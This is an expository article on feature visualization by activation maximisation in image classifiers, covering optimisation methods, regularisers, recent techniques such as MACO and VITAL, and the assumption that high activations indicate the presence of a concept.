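# Feature visualization by activation maximisation and the assumption that neurons encode the presence of concepts

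## Neurons, activations and concepts in an image network

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. In the best-known method, activation maximisation, a researcher picks one unit and searches for the input that maximises the unit's output. For a network that classifies photographs, this input is an image, which people usually interpret as a picture of what the unit detects. If the image is full of dog snouts, they conclude that the unit detects dog snouts.

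That reading rests on the assumption that neurons encode the presence of concepts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) spell out this assumption in *What is Missing?* and argue that neurons in image classifiers also commonly respond more strongly when some concept is absent, and that the most activating image does not show which concept that is. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of the arithmetic inside a network, which is mostly multiplication and addition.

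### From inputs to an activation

An artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers and puts out a single number. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. An activation function turns the pre-activation into the output, or activation. The usual activation function in image networks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the pre-activation z and the activation a are

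z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = max(0, z)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the network's outputs on labelled examples are mostly correct. Nobody chooses what a particular neuron responds to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

Take a made-up neuron with three inputs. They come from earlier neurons that respond to wheels, to car windows and to fur, and their weights are 1.5, 1 and −2. The bias is −0.5. Five images might then give these values:

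| Image | Wheels | Windows | Fur | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A car with a small dog beside it | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A car with a large dog beside it | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2.5 | 0 |
| A large dog | 0 | 0 | 3 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Empty sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The weight of −2 on fur is inhibitory: the more strongly the fur neuron fires, the lower this neuron's pre-activation. Because the fur neuron has its own ReLU, its output is never negative, so the connection can only lower the pre-activation or leave it unchanged.

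The last three rows all have an activation of zero after the ReLU, although their pre-activations differ considerably. Nothing in the picture of the sky excites the neuron, whereas in the picture of the car and the large dog, the wheels and windows excite it but the fur inhibits it more strongly. Hesse and colleagues criticise explanation methods that use only activations after the ReLU, because these methods cannot distinguish a concept that inhibits the neuron from one that has no effect.

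Trained networks contain the same arrangement on a larger scale. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights leading into curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. These neurons fire for a curved line at a certain angle. Each one takes its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. The weights along the shape of the curve are strongly positive when the earlier detector has a similar orientation and negative when it has the opposing one, so a line bending the wrong way reduces the later detector's activation.

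### Layers, channels, logits and directions

A network stacks its neurons in layers. The first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and each later layer receives the activations of the one before. In a convolutional network, the kind that dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s, a neuron receives input only from a small window of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position of the image. All the copies of one neuron make up a channel, whose output is a map of where the pattern they detect occurs in the image and how strongly. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguish the neuron at one position from the whole channel, and they made most of their images by maximising channels. Researchers commonly call a channel a neuron too, because every copy computes the same function.

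Neurons in deeper layers respond to more complicated features. In InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the features progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects, according to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Google Research blog post that announced the article.

The final layer has one output, called a logit, for each class. No ReLU follows this layer, so a logit can be negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of "Irish setter" depends on the logits of all the classes. *Feature Visualization* describes the logits as the evidence for each class and the probabilities as how likely each class is given that evidence.

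One can try to explain mixtures of neurons as well as single neurons. If a layer has 500 neurons, its response to an image is a list of 500 numbers, which is a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and any other direction corresponds to a weighted mixture of neurons. Hesse and colleagues define the activation along a direction as the inner product of the layer's pre-activations with a unit vector in that direction. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations of 2 and 1, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Mixtures can have meanings of their own. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, the visualization of the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

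Studies disagree on whether single neurons are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. An early study by Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found single neurons interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons, and describes this as broadly consistent with both findings. This is a reason to begin with neurons but to study other directions too.

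### The data and the networks

Nearly all the work on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. About a hundred of these are dog breeds, so a network that does well on ImageNet has to distinguish animals that look very similar, and dogs often appear in the results.

Four networks recur. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from Google whose layers split into parallel branches with windows of different sizes. The Distill articles on feature visualization and circuits take most of their examples from it. VGG19 is a plain stack of 19 layers with weights, most of them convolutions over small windows. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer, not a convolutional network. It cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, computes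 the representation of each square using information from all the others, and replaces the ReLU with a smooth variant, the GELU.

### What counts as a concept

Hesse and colleagues define a concept as a family of input patterns that share a common effect on a neuron. Pictures of dog snouts are such a family if they all raise the neuron's activation, or all lower it. This is looser than the ordinary sense of "concept", because people need not be able to name what the patterns have in common. On this definition it is almost trivial that a neuron has concepts. Whether people can recognise and name them is an empirical question, and Olah and colleagues describe researchers as divided over it. After what they say were thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believe the typical neuron is understandable.

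Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the visualizations contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. *Zoom In* describes an example in which one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, no neuron detects only cars, and the car signal is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. A layer can store many features this way because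 a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, distinguishes two terms that are easy to confuse. Researchers observe polysemanticity in single neurons. The post lists examples from 2013 onwards, including a small language model in which Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron. Superposition is a hypothesis about how a whole layer stores information, and it would explain such neurons if it is right.

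Attribution, a method related to feature visualization, takes a given input and scores how much each part of it raised or lowered an output. Feature visualization can show what kind of image would produce a high "Irish setter" logit, while attribution can show which pixels in a particular photograph raised that logit.

### The preferred stimulus

Physiologists who recorded from single cells in animals' visual systems began the habit of describing a neuron by the input that excites it most. Each of these cells responds only to light in a limited area of the retina, called its receptive field. Stephen Kuffler found two types of ganglion cell, the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Light on the centre of the receptive field excites an "on-centre" cell, and light on the surround inhibits it. In an "off-centre" cell, these effects are reversed. Barlow, FitzHugh and Kuffler showed in 1957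 that, because the two effects oppose each other, these cells are less sensitive to diffuse light than to a spot that just fills the centre. David Hubel said in his 1981 Nobel lecture that it took him some time to see why this is useful, which is that the cell's response to a scene hardly changes when the sun goes behind a cloud.

Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed Kuffler's spots to cats while recording from cells in the visual cortex, but the cells did not respond. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how, in 1958, they had been recording from one cell for several hours when it suddenly fired "like a machine gun". They had just slid a glass slide with a black dot into the instrument that projected images onto the cat's retina. They guessed that the dot was irrelevant and that the moving edge of the glass had cast a thin shadow on the eye. The cell responded to that shadow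 as long as its angle was nearly right.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, reported that receptive fields in the cortex, too, usually divide into excitatory and inhibitory regions. In the cells they later called simple cells, these regions are elongated, and the best stimulus is a narrow bar at a particular orientation. The bar lights the excitatory region, and it works well partly because it leaves the inhibitory regions dark. A broader patch of light would excite the cell less.

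Physiologists called such a stimulus the cell's preferred stimulus, and they called the cell an edge detector. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the method from there to cells that respond to faces, or to the actress Halle Berry, and then to machine learning, where it became the study of what excites an artificial neuron. For a long time physiologists found good stimuli through intuition, earlier results and luck, according to *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020). The glass slide is an example of luck. Physiologists also looked mostly at the stimuli that excite a cell and less at those that suppress it, according to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a study of the macaque cortex.

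Strong responses have never been easy to interpret. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, another study of the visual cortex, describes highly activating images as hypotheses about what a cell encodes. It reports that most cells there respond strongly to images with little in common. A single cell might fire for a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Nguyen and colleagues give a simpler example from artificial networks. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the photograph alone does not show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch.

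Researchers studying an artificial network need not rely on luck, because they can read every weight and compute the effect of any change to the input. They can also synthesise an image that contains little except what raises the activation, which may well separate the bird from the branch. But the made-up neuron in the table gives its highest value for a car with no dog near it, and a picture of that car does not show the weight of −2 on fur. What, then, does the input that most excites a neuron reveal about what the neuron encodes?

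## How activation maximisation finds a neuron's most activating input

As an optimisation problem, activation maximisation usually takes this form:

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − R(x)]

Here x is an image written as a list of pixel values, a(x) is the chosen neuron's activation on that image, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph. "Argmax" means the x at which the expression in brackets is highest. The formula omits the network's weights because, unlike in training, they stay fixed and only the image is adjusted.

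*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method. Researchers could already draw a first-layer neuron's weights as a picture, with one weight per pixel. A deeper neuron's weights apply to other neurons, so drawing them does not produce an image. Erhan and colleagues wanted a picture in pixels for a neuron in any layer, and reasoned that the input with the strongest response could be a good first approximation of what the neuron does. They searched for this input x while fixing its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), rather than subtracting a penalty. Some limit is necessary because the search can otherwise often keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast.

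### Gradient ascent on the pixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so nobody can try every combination. The search starts somewhere and climbs:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and note the neuron's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the same kind of derivative for the weights during training, gives all of these numbers in one backward pass.
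4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation has levelled off or after a set number of rounds.

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues write the fourth step as

x_new = x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the step sizes. Researchers sometimes replace the penalty with an operation on the image itself, such as a slight blur before each step. This has the advantage that the operation need not have a derivative.

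The ReLU can prevent the search from starting. If the neuron's pre-activation is negative on the initial noise, the activation is zero and stays at zero when any pixel changes slightly, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction to move in. Maximising the pre-activation avoids this problem. Erhan and colleagues also maximised the pre-activation, although their neurons had a smooth activation function rather than a ReLU.

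### The linear case

For a neuron that only computes a weighted sum, no search is necessary. Let a(x) = w·x, the sum of each weight times its input, and let x have a fixed length r. The sum equals |w| · r · cos θ, where |w| is the length of the list of weights and θ is the angle between w and x. It is highest when the angle is zero, that is, when x points in the same direction as w. So

x* = r · w/|w|

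and the highest activation is r · |w|. A bias would add the same amount for every input and would not change x*.

Take the weights w = (2, 1, −2), whose length is 3, and inputs of length 6. The formula gives x* = (4, 2, −4). Other inputs of the same length do worse:

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| (4, 2, −4) | 8 + 2 + 8 = 18 |
| (4, 4, −2) | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 12 |
| (4, 2, 4) | 8 + 2 − 8 = 2 |
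| (−4, −2, 4) | −18 |

The negative weight appears in the solution as a negative input. If the researcher first subtracts the average brightness, pixels can take negative values, and the solution is an image that is dark wherever the weights are negative. This image shows every weight, positive or negative, up to one overall scale. If inputs cannot fall below zero, as with the outputs of earlier ReLU neurons, the best input of length 6 is instead about (5.4, 2.7, 0), with an activation of 13.4. The third entry would be zero whether its weight was −2 or −200.

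Penalising the input's length gives the same direction as fixing it. Maximising w·x − λ|x|² gives x = w/(2λ), so λ affects only the length of the solution. With λ = 0.25 and the weights above, the solution is again (4, 2, −4).

A deeper neuron has no such formula. Erhan and colleagues show that the gradient for a second-layer neuron is a sum of the first-layer neurons' weight patterns, each multiplied by that neuron's connection to the target neuron and by the slope of its activation function at the current image. For a ReLU, that slope is one if the first-layer neuron is active and zero otherwise. The direction of steepest ascent therefore depends on which first-layer neurons the current image activates, and changes with the image.

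### Why the search produces noise

Without a penalty, the search raises the activation but usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an eight-layer image classifier. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, although no person would recognise one in it.

Activation maximisation can produce noise partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a linear neuron has 150,528 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01 in no visible order, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 to match the sign of its weight adds a barely visible grain to the picture, but increases the activation by about 15. Such grain is rare in photographs, where neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, so training does little to make the network insensitive to it. The same kind of gradient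 step can also produce adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of a tiny, deliberately chosen change. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) connects the noise to these examples.

The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many convolutional networks shrink their maps from layer to layer by skipping positions or by pooling, which merges neighbouring values into one. According to *Feature Visualization*, each such operation leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, because some pixels influence the output more than their neighbours do. The article presents this as an important but partial explanation. If the search runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects in real images usually appears underneath the noise.

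### Penalties and random transformations

The simplest way to prevent extreme pixel values is to penalise the length of the image, treated as a vector of pixel values. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they applied activation maximisation to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they believed nobody had done before. They maximised the score of a class minus λ times the squared length of the image. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result, because they had subtracted that average from the photographs before training.

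A length penalty does not depend on the order of the pixels. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same length, although the first alternates at every pixel. Total variation, another common penalty, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The total is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second. This penalty suppresses static, but also sharp edges, which the neuron may well detect. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several more of these penalties and operations, called regularisers, which gave clearer images in combination.

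With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that the search maximises the neuron's average activation over many slightly different versions. A pattern of static usually depends on the exact alignment of pixels with the network's windows and no longer activates the neuron strongly when the image moves by a few pixels, whereas a dog snout still looks like a snout. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program ran 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

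### Searching in Fourier space

The same images relied on a change of coordinates. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform converts pixel values into the strengths and positions of these waves, and the inverse transform converts them back. This lets the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and it scales up the broad waves so that a step of a given size changes them more. Broad waves contain most of the contrast in photographs, so the steps resemble the differences between photographs. The program also separates the colour channels statistically, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together.

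Every image is still available in the new coordinates, and the same images still produce the highest activation. In practice, a search that stops after some thousands of steps reaches different images, which look much better. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different peaks. The activation was still rising slowly as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not finished. But the coordinates also seemed to reduce fine patterns when all other regularisers were off.

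### Learned image generators

Even with these remedies, an image made for "bell pepper" tends to show scattered pieces of pepper rather than a whole one. Each step improves small areas separately, and several fragments can excite the neuron as much as a whole object.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, restricted the search to images that a second network could draw. This generator takes a code of 4,096 numbers and outputs a picture. Its training consisted of reconstructing ImageNet photographs from the activations of one of CaffeNet's later layers, while a further network tried to distinguish the reconstructions from the originals. To visualise a neuron, the search changes only the code h and solves

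h* = argmax over h of [a(G(h)) − λ|h|]

where G(h) is the generated picture and λ is 0.005. The program also keeps each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. The resulting pictures looked almost real and usually contained whole objects.

The generated pictures looked best when the network under study was CaffeNet, which the generator had learned from. With the same generator, they were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator may suit only networks similar to CaffeNet, or that gradients may propagate less well through deeper networks.

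Realistic pictures can be harder to interpret. If a generated picture of a lawn mower contains grass, the grass may be there because it raises the activation, or because the generator rarely produces a mower without it. Nguyen and colleagues treat the grass as good evidence that the neuron responds to it. *Feature Visualization* is more cautious about all learned generators, because it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the generator. This caution seems justified for anything that usually appears with the object.

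### Fixing the strength of each wave

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tried to get realistic images without a generator. They found that the Fourier method failed on newer networks such as ResNet50V2 and Vision Transformers, however many random transformations they added. When they averaged the Fourier spectra of the images the method produced for every ImageNet class in a Vision Transformer, the fine waves were much stronger than in photographs.

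The MACO method sets the magnitude, or strength, of each wave that makes up the image to its average over natural images. It optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves' crests lie. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so optimising them can still produce recognisable shapes, while the fixed magnitudes keep the amount of fine detail natural. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of quantities to optimise and removes the need for a penalty. The only random transformations left are adding a little noise and cropping the image.

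Fel and colleagues then gave the images to six other classifiers. When the images visualized classes of a Vision Transformer, the classifiers recognised 48 to 84 per cent of MACO's images and 25 to 62 per cent of the Fourier method's, depending on the classifier. They also asked 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, excited an output neuron more. Some participants first saw visualizations of the neuron, and others saw none. Those shown MACO's images chose correctly more often than those shown Fourier images, whose accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants shown no visualization.

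Fel and colleagues reached much higher activations when they removed parts of the method. On FlexiViT, another Vision Transformer, MACO's images reached an average logit of 5.1. Without cropping and added noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class. Removing the Fourier method's transformations raised its logit from 3.2 to 12.4. The pictures that researchers publish and interpret therefore usually activate the neuron far less than other images the same search can find. They are the most activating images only within a set that someone chose because people can make sense of it. Nguyen and colleagues had likewise found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

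### Choosing what to maximise

The function a(x) can be the activation of a single neuron at one position, or it can combine the activations of a whole channel or layer. For a single neuron, the search produces one small pattern inside the neuron's window and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For a channel, the program sums or averages the activations over all positions, so the pattern tends to appear many times across the image. Repetition in a channel visualization is therefore poor evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to repeated patterns. DeepDream, a technique known for its dreamlike pictures, raises all the activations of a layer at once.

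The target can also be the activation along a direction in activation space. Similarly, Fel and colleagues optimised images to match the activation patterns of mixtures of neurons that another method had extracted from ResNet-50. They placed the resulting images next to photographic patches that activated the same mixture.

For an output class, one can maximise either the logit or the probability. The probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so a search can raise it by reducing the evidence for those classes. In a network with two classes, for example, logits of 5 and 4 give the first class a probability of 73 per cent, while logits of 2 and −3 give it more than 99 per cent, even though its own logit is lower. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit for this reason, and their images were visibly worse when they tried the probability. *Feature Visualization* also reports worse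 images from maximising the probability, but offers another possible reason, that the softmax function may be harder to optimise through.

The logit also has a weakness, because nothing in the objective discourages an image from exciting other outputs. Maximising "hartebeest" in CaffeNet, for example, is likely to excite "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. The logit is suitable for finding what drives a neuron, but Nguyen and colleagues recommend the probability, or its logarithm, for seeing what distinguishes that neuron from the rest of its layer.

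### Searching a dataset instead

Instead of synthesising an image, a researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most, often the top nine. Because these are real photographs, the search cannot produce adversarial static. The researcher can also use the same data to find photographs that activate the neuron moderately or least.

Erhan and colleagues first considered selecting the existing images that activate the neuron most. But it is unclear how many images to keep and how to combine them, and often only part of an image causes the activation. A collection also contains only what somebody has photographed, so it may lack the picture that would show whether the neuron responds to a bird or to the branch it sits on.

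Cutting the photographs into patches helps with some of these problems. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in the early layers of a Vision Transformer often respond to very few of an image's patches, sometimes just one. The full image is then uninformative, so the study displays the most activating patches. For convolutional networks, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes a method that enlarges the neuron's activation map to the size of the photograph, blurs it slightly and keeps the area above a threshold. It then crops the photograph to the largest connected region and darkens the less active parts. An older procedure, which Nguyen and colleagues compared with their own, slides a small cover over the photograph and records where the activation drops.

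An activation map only shows where the neuron was active. The covering procedure shows more, because it changes the input and measures the effect, but people normally use it to look for drops in activation. In both cases, the evidence comes from photographs that already excite the neuron strongly.

Researchers can check an interpretation based on synthesised images against dataset images, and vice versa. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1. A single synthesised image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Further synthesised images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had a furry texture. The dataset images broadly confirmed that the neuron responds to fur, but they also included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

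### Local maxima and facets

Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, where no small change to the image increases the neuron's activation. A very different image may activate the neuron more strongly. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars might have one local maximum among images of cats and another among images of cars, and a single run reaches at most one of them.

Erhan and colleagues checked how much the starting point matters by running each search from nine random images. Their networks were trained on either 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most of the nine runs led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They kept the run with the highest activation for each neuron, and found that the patterns mostly excited the neuron they were made for and not its neighbours. But with 20-by-20-pixel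 patches, the runs no longer led to a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked well earlier because the images were simple.

Repeating the search is a weak test for larger networks as well. Nguyen and colleagues report that runs from different random images often end at similar pictures, even for neurons known to respond to several kinds of input, or facets. One such neuron, a face detector in CaffeNet, responds to both human and lion faces. Ten similar pictures from ten runs may only mean that most random starting points lead to the same local maximum.

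Researchers therefore try to make the optimisation produce more varied images. One approach sorts the training images into groups and starts a run from the average image of each. Another synthesises several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. In *Feature Visualization*, this term compares which channels are active together in each image, a measure borrowed from programs that imitate painting styles. For unit 9 of layer mixed5a, this method produced several types of ball, where an ordinary run had produced one image. Rewarding difference can also introduce features unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, and nobody has a principled way to decide how different the images should be. Both approaches still search for high activations, so they look only for what excites the neuron.

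### Methods since 2025

Activation maximisation has required some adaptation for Vision Transformers. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, visualized many variants of the architecture. They found that neurons in transformers trained with language supervision, where the network learns from text that accompanies images, respond to semantic concepts more than to visual features. Zhu and Cangelosi later used a single procedure for three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. The transformer represents each square of the image as a list of numbers, so they summed the entry at one position in the list over all the squares and treated the sum as a channel. They then optimised in Fourier space for 1,000 steps.

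For the "ladybug" output, all four networks produced red patterns with black spots. ViT-B/16's images were more diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to the way transformers combine information from the entire image. The diffuseness could also come from their method, because they let the search change the magnitudes as well as the phases, and Fel and colleagues had found that this produces unnatural images for transformers.

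*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with matching to reference images, which are photographs of a class or, for an inner neuron, the patches that activate it most. The method adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. This discourages repetition, because a hundred copies of a dog's eye would activate an eye detector at far more positions than any photograph does. The references may also share irrelevant content, such as grass behind animals, so the method can weight each activation by an attribution score for how much it contributed to the target neuron.

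Görgün and colleagues tested whether the images were recognisable by using CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, to classify them. The table gives the percentage it classified correctly.

| Network visualised | Real photographs | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
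| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

The 58 participants in a user study also rated VITAL's images higher and described them more accurately. MACO's scores here are much lower than in the evaluation by Fel and colleagues, but the two sets of scores are not comparable because that evaluation used other networks, larger images and ordinary classifiers in place of CLIP. VITAL still has a very large advantage within the table, but its images resemble the reference photographs because its objective requires it. For an inner neuron, VITAL comes closer to summarising the top patches than to searching independently, so if those patches are misleading, its images probably will be too.

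Other recent work changes what the search adjusts or what it maximises. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises the words of a prompt for a frozen image generator until the generated picture activates the target neurons. *SALVE* (2025) still optimises pixels with the standard length penalty, total variation penalty and random transformations, but it maximises the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one concept, even where the layer's neurons respond to several.

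Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared ordinary channels and sparse-autoencoder features as targets in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images by removing noise in many steps. They optimised the compressed version of the image that the network works on. They started each search from an image generated while artificially amplifying the target. Without this starting point, every search in their tests collapsed into noise, for both kinds of target.

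With this method, many of the autoencoder features gave clear pictures, including human figures and roses. One feature gave coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its most activating dataset images had no object in common, and their shared diagonal composition was hard to notice without the synthesised picture. The ordinary channels mostly gave fragments. One channel's picture was a mixture of eyes, paws, fur and feathers. It reached an activation of 14.3, where the channel normally stays between 3 and 5, so the failure did not come from too low an activation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the method on only 30 channels and 30 features and judged the pictures by eye, so it is uncertain how often the improvement occurs.

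## The step from the most activating input to the encoded concept

Suppose an image full of dog snouts activates a neuron more than any other image found. The conclusion that the neuron detects dog snouts needs four further premises:

- The dog snouts, and not something else in the image, cause the high activation.
- Whatever causes the highest activations also causes the lower ones.
- The neuron responds to only one concept.
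- Nothing important to the neuron's behaviour acts by lowering its activation.

The last premise is the presence assumption, which in its more familiar, positive form holds that a high activation indicates the presence of some concept in the input. Hesse and colleagues describe the assumption as implicit in feature visualization, but some researchers state it openly. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) do so in *DORA*, which introduces a method for finding neurons that have learned unwanted concepts. They explain that researchers concentrate on the highest activations because, with functions like the ReLU, positive values typically signify that specific patterns exist in the input.

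### How each premise can fail

Any of these premises can be false while the other three are true. For example, a neuron might respond only to snow, in a dataset where the snowiest photographs happen to show sled dogs. A researcher who looked at those photographs might well label it a sled-dog neuron. Snow accounts for the neuron's activation at every level and nothing suppresses it, but the label names the wrong part of the picture. The "Siberian husky" logit of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, may be a real case. When Bykov and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the network, the highest activations came from teams of dogs pulling sleds, and photographs with snowy backgrounds also scored high. It is unclear from the photographs how much the dogs and the snow each contribute.

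A synthesised image can separate the two more easily. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing how it classifies photographs.

The premise about the range fails for a neuron that responds to all birds, with activations of 9 for eagles, 6 for herons and 3 for sparrows. The nine photographs that activate it most all show eagles. The birds do cause the activation, and "bird" is a single concept, but the label "eagle" is wrong for most of the photographs that activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that neuron 140 in ResNet-50's last block of layers similarly responds to different types of birds at different levels of activation.

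Suppose a simplified version of unit 55 in InceptionV1 responds equally to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If both appear equally often at every level of activation, the inputs at the top of the range are representative of the rest, but a single image of a cat face leaves out the cars.

The made-up car neuron with a negative weight on fur violates only the presence assumption. The wheels and windows cause the activation, every image that activates it contains a car, and no other concept excites it. But a researcher who has seen only its most activating image, a car, has no reason to expect that a large dog in the image stops the neuron from activating.

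This example treats the range as the activations after the ReLU. If the range also includes negative pre-activations, the premise about the range fails as well, because the inputs at the bottom are large dogs and those at the top are cars. A study of a neuron's "full range" after the ReLU can therefore miss the inputs that push it below zero.

The failures also need different remedies. More runs or more top photographs may reveal the car fronts that share a neuron with cat faces, and photographs with moderate activations will reveal the herons and sparrows. More top images will not reveal the dog, because it lowers the activation and the search selects for high activation.

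### What people can predict from the images

If the images show what a neuron detects, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants looked at reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. One photograph was among those that activated the channel most and the other among those that activated it least, so guessing would be right half the time.

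In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues asked ten people familiar with convolutional networks to judge 45 channels. Participants were right 82 per cent of the time when their reference images were synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization*. With photographs, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, they did little better than chance. The synthesised images therefore gave participants information about the channels, but less than the photographs, which had been included as a simple baseline.

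However, participants in this experiment always saw nine images with very low activations beside the nine with very high activations. The researchers selected both sets by the channel's average value before the ReLU, so the low-activation images could show what suppresses the channel. A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other channels, varied the number of reference images and whether they included low-activation ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three of the conditions.

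| Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine high and nine low | 82 | 92 |
| Second experiment, nine high and nine low | 72 | 91 |
| Second experiment, one high and none low | 65 | 73 |

The last two rows differ in both the number and the kind of images, so they do not isolate the effect of the low-activation images. Borowski and colleagues report that adding either more images or low-activation ones tended to help, especially with photographs, although some differences were not statistically significant. Three participants said that the low-activation images were important to their decisions. This makes sense, because one of the two new photographs always had a very low activation. Someone who noticed that it resembled the low-activation reference images could choose correctly without knowing what the channel detects.

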